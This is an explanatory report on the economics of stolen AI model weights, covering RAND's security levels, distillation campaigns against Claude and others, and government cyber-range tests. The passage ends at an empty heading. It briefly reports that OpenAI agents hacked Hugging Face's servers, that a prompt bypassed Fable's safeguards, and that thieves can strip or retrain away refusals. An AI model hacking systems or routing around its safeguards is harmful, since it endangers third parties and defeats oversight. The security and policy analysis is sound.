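# The gap between what an AI developer loses when its model weights are stolen and what society loses

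## Model weights, theft, and costs that fall on outsiders

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend large sums to produce them, then keep them on guarded servers and sell access to the model over the internet. If a thief copies the weights, the company still has its own copy and can keep selling access, though it may lose some business. Outsiders may lose much more, for instance if the thief uses the model to break into computers, passes it on to others, or is a state trying to catch up with rivals in AI.

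Economists have long pointed out that someone who pays for protection but bears only part of the damage when that protection fails has a reason to buy too little of it. For AI developers, the concern is greatest where the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, because defending against one is very expensive and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. It is uncertain how much a theft would harm outsiders, and in some cases they might even gain from it.

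### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explained why this makes a copy so useful. Someone rebuilding a leading model from scratch would need the data, the training methods and a lot of computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.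 These figures are for an older generation of models, but they give a rough idea of how much of the expense a thief avoids.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic took such steps against users who had misused its Claude models, some in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can take a model home. He was talking about published weights, but the same holds for stolen ones.

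Outsiders can also get some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can be legitimate, but American lawmakers object when it involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or breaches of a company's terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model, so the word "theft" sometimes covers both distillation and the taking of weights. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller still has to pay for training, gets an imitation that may fall short of the original, and must send the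 developer many queries, which the developer can monitor and limit.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, much as a thief could, but the developer has chosen this, and RAND notes that securing particular copies no longer has any value. Stealing a closed model adds little if a free one can do the same things, though the match may be only partial. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top American models overall but beats some of them on particular tasks.

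### RAND's security levels and the attackers behind them

RAND graded the protection of weights on a five-level scale, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research secrets, reprinted the attacker classes with a rough size for each.

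| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
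| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

SL5 covers attacks by a state that has made one particular model its priority. SL4 covers the same states' routine operations, and the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 of these a year. A high budget in the table does not mean that few states could afford the attempt. RAND points out that a state that already has the tools and access pays far less for one more operation than the full cost of developing them.

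RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach that level. Its SL5 benchmark includes a completely isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. A developer would probably need help from the national security community to meet the full benchmark. The experts RAND interviewed agreed about the lower end of the scale but disagreed about the upper end. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, a company that declines to pay for SL5 may not be underspending.

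Two 2026 papers give different dates for SL5. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take active government support and at least five years, which means 2031 at the earliest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a cross-industry task force, sets a goal rather than a forecast. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of choosing to. The task force leaves open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

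### Private loss, external cost and social cost

Suppose the hose on a washing machine in an upstairs flat has worn thin and has a one in ten chance of bursting this year. If it bursts, the owner will have to spend $200 drying out the floor, and the neighbour below will have to spend $2,000 on a new ceiling. A new hose costs $50. It isn't worth the money to the owner, who would save an expected $20, even though the two households together would save an expected $220. The damage to the ceiling is an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone who did not make it. If the law made the owner pay for the ceiling, the owner would internalise the cost and buy the hose.

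The same accounting works for stolen weights:

- **Private loss (L_P)** is what the robbed developer itself loses, in money.
- **External cost (L_E)** is what everyone other than the developer and the thief loses, less what they gain.
- **The external cost ratio (γ)** is L_E divided by L_P. In the case of the hose it is 2,000/200, or 10.
- **Social cost** is L_P + L_E − T, where T is any part of the private loss that merely changes hands.

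If a thief gains $400 million of profit that the developer would otherwise have made, the developer loses that amount but the world as a whole does not, so the last term, T, subtracts it. If customers gain because prices fall, L_E already counts that gain, so subtracting it under T would count it twice.

Suppose a theft costs the developer $1 billion, including the $400 million it loses when customers move to competitors, and costs outsiders $5 billion. Then γ is 5 and the social cost is $5.6 billion, because competitors gain the $400 million. The developer still counts the full $1 billion when deciding what to spend on security, because losing a customer hurts it just as much wherever the customer goes.

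γ need not be large, or even positive, because outsiders sometimes benefit when weights are available. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company investigated with open-weight models because the guardrails on leading closed models blocked the work, CBS News reported. This was a lawful use of published weights, but it shows why the definition of external cost subtracts outsiders' gains.

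### The argument in four steps

With these terms, the case that developers underprotect their weights is short:

1. Theft of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, harms people outside the company.
2. The company does not pay for that harm.
3. It therefore buys less security than would be worth buying if everyone's losses counted.
4. The shortfall is greatest against the most capable attackers.

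The invented theft above illustrates the fourth step. A measure that cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the developer and $560 million to society. If the measure costs $20 million, the developer buys it out of self-interest and the externality makes no difference. If it costs $300 million, the developer declines, although buying it would benefit society overall. Basic protections tend to resemble the $20 million measure, while defences against a state's priority operation are much more likely to resemble the $300 million one.

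The reasoning is older than modern AI. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many security failures come from bad incentives rather than bad technology. For example, people would pay to protect their own computers from viruses, but had little reason to pay to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Anderson and Tyler Moore, surveys the field that grew around this idea. They observe that systems are especially prone to fail when the people guarding them do not suffer from the failure.

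An early application to AI is *Securing Large AI Models Against Theft*, a class memo that Harrison D., a Georgetown student, wrote in about spring 2023. He called the risks of model theft "largely externalities" and added that companies that neglect them may outcompete companies that don't. He also noted that a thief might use the model only in countries where the developer expected little profit anyway, such as China. Theft by a foreign state, the case that worries governments, could therefore do a lot of harm while costing the developer few sales. RAND argued in 2024 that letting each company set its own security is reasonable where the company is responsible mainly for its own finances, but much less so where a breach has broad effects on society.

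Gekker and colleagues make the argument most directly. They argue that each further layer of protection on the way to SL5 costs much more than the one before, while the benefits, such as lower national security risk, spread across society. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from the paper's recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with this in mind. In this passage, they reason from incentives and don't estimate what society would lose, so a reader can accept the argument and still not know whether γ is 0.5 or 50.

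The argument can also fail. Harm to outsiders depends on who the thief is and what is already free to download. Courts, insurers or customers may make the developer pay for part of the damage. The developer will underspend only if more security would lower the chance of theft and its own stake is too small to justify buying that security. But Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating research inside the company and less from serving customers. A thief would then take something the developer badly wants to keep to itself, so L_P could rise along with L_E, and the outside harm might grow enormously without γ changing much.

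### The public record of theft

Past cases do little to settle these questions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. The two were Meta's LLaMA, which someone leaked in 2023 within days of Meta giving researchers access, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The report and RAND's count are compatible if a leak through people the developer gave access to does not count as theft. Neither leak helps much in estimating the losses from a state's operation to steal a closely guarded model.

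The absence of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. State intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The record is therefore thinnest for OC5 attackers, against whom the argument predicts the largest shortfall.

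On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illicit access to model weights, and for an account of the companies' defences. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters report, Alper wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had described many instances of Chinese companies distilling their models, but that few cases of stolen weights were known.

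Khanna's letters describe two different harms to outsiders. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, while theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. His request covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. This makes it more useful than a list of thefts, because the value of extra security depends on how often capable attackers try, and only the companies and the intelligence services are now in a position to know that. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters.

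## What the developer itself loses

Stolen weights can cost the developer money in two ways. Someone may use them to compete, which takes sales, pushes prices down and shortens the developer's lead. And if the developer discovers the theft, it has to investigate, repair its systems, pay lawyers and reassure customers and investors. A thief who stays hidden and doesn't compete causes almost none of these losses.

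Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to list on the stock market in November 2026, so its finances give an idea of the sums at stake. The share sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is a yearly rate of about $67 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion.

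### Lost sales, lower prices and a shorter lead

Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, and a thief diverts 2% of its sales for six months by selling access to a stolen copy of its model. The developer loses $60 billion × 0.02 × 0.5, or $0.6 billion, in sales. This example is only illustrative, since no known theft gives a basis for the 2%.

The thief would need a lot of computing power to divert even that much. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which models improve mainly by computing for longer on each task. A thief running a stolen model as widely as today's leading services would then pay far more to run it than the developer had paid to train it, so skipping the training would save relatively little. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post by Banerjee, argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it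 lacks the chips and economies of scale.

The thief would also need willing customers. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect businesses and governments to be relatively averse to risk, and such buyers would probably avoid a model of doubtful origin. Open-weight models, which are cheap and legal, are a rough comparison. They handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A stolen frontier model might take more of the spending because it would be a closer substitute for the original.

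A reasonable guess is that the diversion could last six months, or longer if the thief also stole the next model. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of its latest quarter's revenue, so a copy of today's model would lose much of its commercial value within about half a year.

When a developer loses customers, its profit may fall by less than its revenue because it may need fewer chips. But Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of business conditions. A developer with contracts like these saves little when a customer leaves, unless it was short of computing power and can use the freed capacity for something else.

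Cutting prices could cost the developer more than losing customers, since a price cut usually applies to everyone who stays. The developer in the example would lose $1.5 billion if competition from the copy forced it to cut prices by 5% for six months and usage didn't rise. But one stolen model may add little pressure in a market where prices are already falling fast. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, and Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It would be hard to tell how much of the next price cut was due to a theft.

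The developer's lead over its rivals is the hardest loss to price. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. On that estimate, someone who steals a newly released model gains about four months over someone who waits for a free equivalent. An unreleased model would be worth more to a thief, especially one that speeds up AI research inside the company. In Zvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic bases its business plan on AI that improves AI and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is right, losing the lead could cost far more than $0.6 billion. But Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture and little else about how the developer made it, so the thief may not be able to build the next one.

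### Investigation, legal costs and reputation

Past breaches at other companies suggest that the direct costs of a discovered breach are usually modest. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, analysed 12,000 cyber incidents from a private dataset that insurers use. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports his findings that the typical breach cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's yearly revenue. He counted the costs of investigation, customer notification, credit monitoring and legal action. Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to spend more on security, but added that they might already be "doing the right thing" if their losses were no worse than other costs of business.

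The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied 103 of the most severe incidents since 2015 and found a median loss of $47 million, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Losses exceeded $100 million in 28% of them, and five companies (Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx) each lost more than $1 billion.

Estimates also depend on what the researcher counts. eWeek compared Romanosky's $200,000 with a $150 million figure from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, which included lost customers, lost intellectual property and damage to the brand. The items Romanosky left out would likely matter most for a stolen model. If the 0.4% applied to the developer in the example, it would come to $240 million, but his sample consists of ordinary companies, many of which had lost personal data rather than their main product.

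A developer that loses only weights has few customers to notify, but it has to work out how the thief got in and keep them out, which may be very hard if the thief is a state. The work also takes engineers away from products. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to a source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. No one has linked that decision to a theft of weights, but it suggests how disruptive a serious repair could be.

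Legal costs depend heavily on who the thief is. A developer can sue a rival company, as xAI and others have done over employees who allegedly took confidential files to new jobs. It is unlikely to recover money from a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous criminal. Lawsuits by people the thief harmed could cost the developer much more, but only if courts hold it responsible for the thief's actions.

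The damage to the developer's reputation is greatest if customers conclude that their data is unsafe, or if someone does visible harm with the stolen copy. Part of that damage would fall on other developers. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The robbed company has no reason to count the damage to its competitors, which is part of the external cost.

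### Three thieves compared

The developer's total loss depends on who steals the weights. The entries in this table are judgements based on the points above, because there are no measured losses.

| | State that uses the copy secretly | Commercial rival | Criminal who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Almost none | Large if the rival has the chips and the customers | Spread over many users and hosts; limited if large buyers stay away |
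| Lower prices | Little effect | Some pressure | More pressure, because anyone with chips can offer the model |
| Shorter lead | Only if the state helps its own AI companies | Over one rival | Over every rival willing to use the copy |
| Chance of discovery | Low | Moderate; higher if the rival sells the model openly | Almost certain |
| Investigation, legal costs and reputation | Only if someone discovers the theft | Repairs and probably a lawsuit | Immediate and public |

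A state that uses the model for surveillance or cyberattacks takes no customers from the developer, and Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China anyway. The state also has reasons not to compete openly or publish the weights. Banerjee notes that public knowledge of the theft would harm it diplomatically, and that the developer could recognise its own model, for example by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. A state could still hurt the developer commercially by passing the model to its own AI industry.

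A simple formula separates the losses that depend on discovery from those that don't. Let C be the commercial loss that follows whether or not anyone discovers the theft, D the further loss that discovery sets off, and q the probability of discovery. The developer's expected loss from a theft is then:

L_P = C + qD

Suppose D is $500 million. If a criminal publishes the weights, q is close to 1, and the developer's expected loss is close to $500 million plus any lost business. If the thief is a state that takes no customers and has a 10% chance of being caught, C is zero and the expected loss is $50 million, even though the state may have taken the same file and may do more harm with it.

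When nobody discovers a theft, D never appears in the company's accounts. C may appear, but as disappointing sales that managers blame on ordinary competition. A company that sets its security budget by its recorded losses would therefore count the theft as costing nothing. The formula also gives the company a reason not to search hard for past thefts, because doing so raises q and with it the company's own costs, although the search may also let it stop a thief before the weights leave.

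There is some reason to think q is low. Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, said in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He was commenting on the October 2026 arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The engineer's lawyer stressed that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets. According to NDTV, some OpenAI employees had warned for years that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. This evidence concerns secrets in general, and weights may be much better guarded.

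### A fall in the company's value

A developer's shareholders could lose far more from a theft than the $0.6 billion of diverted sales, which is small for a company of this size. If news of the theft cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 5%, they would lose $50 billion, more than 80 times as much. Outsiders lost $5 billion in the previous section's hypothetical theft, so the external cost ratio γ is about 8 if the private loss is $0.6 billion, but only 0.1 if it is $50 billion. With the larger loss, the developer has almost as much reason as society to prevent the theft.

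Such a fall would reduce the personal wealth of the people in charge. The Paypers reported that Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10% of the company. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 5% drop would reduce the value of their stake by about $5 billion.

Economists can test whether 5% is realistic with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost 2.1% of their market value on average within two days. The same percentage of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion value at its first close would be about $27 billion. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that when hackers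 took customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of the attack. Both results are weak evidence about the theft of weights, which are not customer data, and a percentage from smaller companies may not hold for a trillion-dollar one.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so a fall after the theft already includes repairs, lawsuits and lost future sales. Adding the fall to those items would count them twice. A lasting $50 billion fall in the developer's market value makes sense only if the theft reduces the value of all its future profits by that much. This is hard to believe for a six-month-old model that the developer is about to replace. It is easier to believe if the thief takes an unreleased model and investors conclude that the developer can't keep any lead for long.

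Share prices also move for many other reasons. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the shares closed about 15% below their high for the day, with no theft involved. A temporary dip costs the company itself little unless it needs to sell shares or borrow at the time. Investors can react only to a theft they know about, so the $50 billion belongs in D. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is $5 billion. That is still a strong reason to spend on security, and probably the best argument against assuming that L_P is always small.

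### Losses that are someone else's gain

Some of the developer's loss is not a loss to society. Suppose a rival takes the $600 million of sales and charges the same prices. It spends $200 million renting chips and keeps $400 million as profit. The developer loses the full $600 million because it still has to pay for its idle chips. The rival's $400 million profit is the transfer, T, so if nobody else gains or loses, the social cost is the $200 million spent on extra chips.

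If the rival charges half as much, that changes who gains from the theft but not the social cost. Customers then save $300 million, which lowers the external cost L_E to minus $300 million, and the rival keeps $100 million. The social cost is 600 − 300 − 100, or $200 million again.

A developer may therefore care more than society does about theft by an ordinary commercial rival. In this example, it would pay up to $600 million to prevent a theft that costs society $200 million. The argument that companies underspend on security depends on other harms, such as misuse of the stolen copy. It must also account for research that developers might abandon if they expected rivals to take the results.

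Governments may not accept this accounting. If the rival is Chinese, an American official could reasonably treat the rival's $400 million gain as a loss to the United States and refuse to subtract it. Investigation and repair, by contrast, use up skilled people's time without giving anyone an equal gain.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Developers have fought most publicly over losses to rivals who never took the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations, and Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. In September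 American security agencies warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The campaigns targeted abilities that set Claude apart from its competitors, including coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This looks like the behaviour of the commercial rival in the table, for whom the newest model is worth the most. Anthropic responded by building systems to detect suspicious traffic, tightening its checks on new accounts and sharing information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

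Anthropic did not estimate its lost revenue. It argued mainly on national security grounds, warning that distilled models would lack safeguards and that distillation undermines American export controls on chips. This concern may well have been sincere, but limits on its rivals' chips would also help Anthropic commercially, so we can't tell from this case which motive was stronger.

Anthropic's detection of DeepSeek and MiniMax shows how much discovery depends on the thief using the developer's own service. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in DeepSeek's case, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. None of these methods would reveal a stolen copy of the weights running on the thief's own machines.

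## Harm to outsiders through misuse and further copying

A state or gang that secretly runs a stolen model may cause the developer almost no loss and still do a lot of damage to other people. That damage is the misuse part of the external cost, L_E. Theft doesn't automatically lead to it, because the thief has to find computers that can run the model, remove its safeguards and turn its answers into actual harm, and any of these steps may fail.

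### From a stolen file to harm

Weights are useless until someone loads them onto suitable chips. The cost of doing this at scale, which Ord stressed, is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to serve millions of people, but a thief who wants to break into computers needs much less. In a British government test published in December 2026, a leading model took over a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. A hundred such attacks would cost about $17,000. A thief without the developer's efficient data centres would pay more, but a criminal gang could afford even ten times as much. Export controls on chips and identity checks by cloud companies might stop a small group that owns no hardware, but they would do little against a state with its own data centres.

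Weights that worked only on the developer's own machines would be a stronger obstacle. Two of Gekker and colleagues' ten most important priorities are technologies that could help. One is confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a protected part of the hardware while the model runs. The other is a tamper-resistant module made specially to hold weights. If these worked well, someone who copied the file would get encrypted data without the key. But the industry still has to design and build the module.

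Safeguards would hardly slow the thief down. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the thief can leave them out. Others are refusals trained into the model, which further training can undo. The developer also loses its last resort, turning the model off. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its Fable and Mythos models, after reports of a prompt that bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*.

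The remaining obstacles to misuse lie outside the model. Making a biological weapon still takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Security staff may notice an attack on a network and cut off the connection. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that governments should concentrate on the inputs needed to turn an AI ability into a particular harm, because these may stay scarce after the models become easy to get.

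Further copying increases the risk of harm because each new holder could also misuse the model. A state that stole a model to gain an advantage has good reason to keep it secret, but its own staff could leak it, or another thief could take it. For example, if five groups hold copies and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

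A leak to the public is effectively permanent. A court can order a website to delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can easily upload it again without the developer knowing who they are. Sanctions don't solve this either. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, points out that putting a company on the American Entity List restricts exports to that company but doesn't stop an American from downloading a model it has published. He was writing about lawful releases, and courts might treat stolen files more harshly, but they would still have to find every copy.

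### Tests of cyberattack ability

The best evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built several such networks, known as cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to gain full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

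Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared a second range that had defeated the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

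AISI acknowledged that these were easy targets. Nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account on the research side, which would give them control of the research systems.

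AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened cyber range, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

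AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A thief would also run the model without them, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what an ordinary customer could do. The other simplifications matter more. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security reported that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

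Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or human help might improve the results.

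Someone who stole one of these models could probably break into many poorly defended organisations cheaply, and perhaps some well-defended ones. The damage would depend largely on the victims. Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, disconnect old systems they can't update, and practise isolating and restoring the rest. He acknowledged none of this advice was new, which suggests that many organisations have not followed it.

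Attackers are already using AI to do real harm. The Jakarta Post reported separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reported that an AI-powered attack took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Neither outlet linked these attacks to stolen weights, and the attacks also show that attackers can get useful AI without stealing it from a developer.

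### Weapons and manipulation

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, since nobody can safely test the whole process. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That doesn't show that the models would provide this help.

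In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether AI helped novices with laboratory biology. They found no significant effect. The trial compared similar people with and without the models, so it measured what AI adds to what people could do anyway. But a result that isn't significant can still be compatible with a modest effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and the cyber ability of models, at least, has improved a lot since then. Its participants were novices, whereas a state that steals a model may already employ trained biologists. The trial can't show whether the model would speed up difficult research for them.

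Companies added safeguards to their models in response to their own tests. If the models do help with weapons, those safeguards were part of what made it reasonable to offer the models to the public, and a thief removes them. If the models don't help, losing the safeguards makes little difference. The published evidence doesn't show which is true, so the same theft could be almost harmless or very dangerous in this respect.

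International bodies may not prevent such misuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear safeguards, but it has no mandate to monitor AI models that terrorists or other non-state groups might obtain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*. The agency still helps control nuclear material, which no model can supply.

Manipulation probably adds less to the harm from a theft. Bengio and colleagues reported that, in experiments, AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human writing. But free models can already write persuasive text, and a propagandist also needs accounts, an audience and platforms that don't remove the posts. A stolen frontier model might do better in long personal conversations, but its advantage over a free model is probably smaller than in hacking.

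### Counting only the extra harm

If a gang would have broken into a hospital anyway with a free model, the theft of a better model didn't cause the break-in. The misuse part of L_E includes only harm that would not have happened without the theft:

Misuse cost = (H₁ − H₀) × t

H₁ is the yearly harm with the stolen copy in use, H₀ is the yearly harm without it, and t is the time in years until the same ability is available elsewhere. H₀ can be substantial, since it includes harm from open-weight models, from customers who bypass the safeguards on official services, and from attackers who need no AI.

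Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is roughly consistent with that estimate. Stout wrote that even sceptical observers considered K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026, and that the gap may now be quarters rather than years.

Suppose a stolen model adds $20 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks and fraud. Over four months, it adds $20 billion × 4/12, or about $6.7 billion. If the thief needs a month to get the copy working, it adds harm for only three months, or $5 billion. Attackers may do just as much harm after the four months, but the theft no longer adds to it because they could use a free model by then.

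Four months may be the wrong value of t for a particular theft. If the thief takes a model six months before its release, t is closer to ten months. The lag also differs between abilities, so a free model that matches the stolen one at writing software may still be worse at breaking into networks. Finally, t would grow if the companies that now publish strong models stopped doing so.

Further copying mainly affects H₁. A leaked copy may have thousands of users, who can attack more targets than one thief with a secret copy. If publication raised the extra harm from $20 billion to $100 billion a year, the harm over four months would rise from $6.7 billion to $33 billion, even if the free equivalent arrived on the same date.

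Even a short lag can leave defenders exposed. The Straits Times gave the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one more weakness, the attacker gets in. This argument is strongest when the thief takes an unreleased model. If the developer already sells access to the model, defenders can usually buy it, although they may not all do so in time.

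### The rare catastrophe

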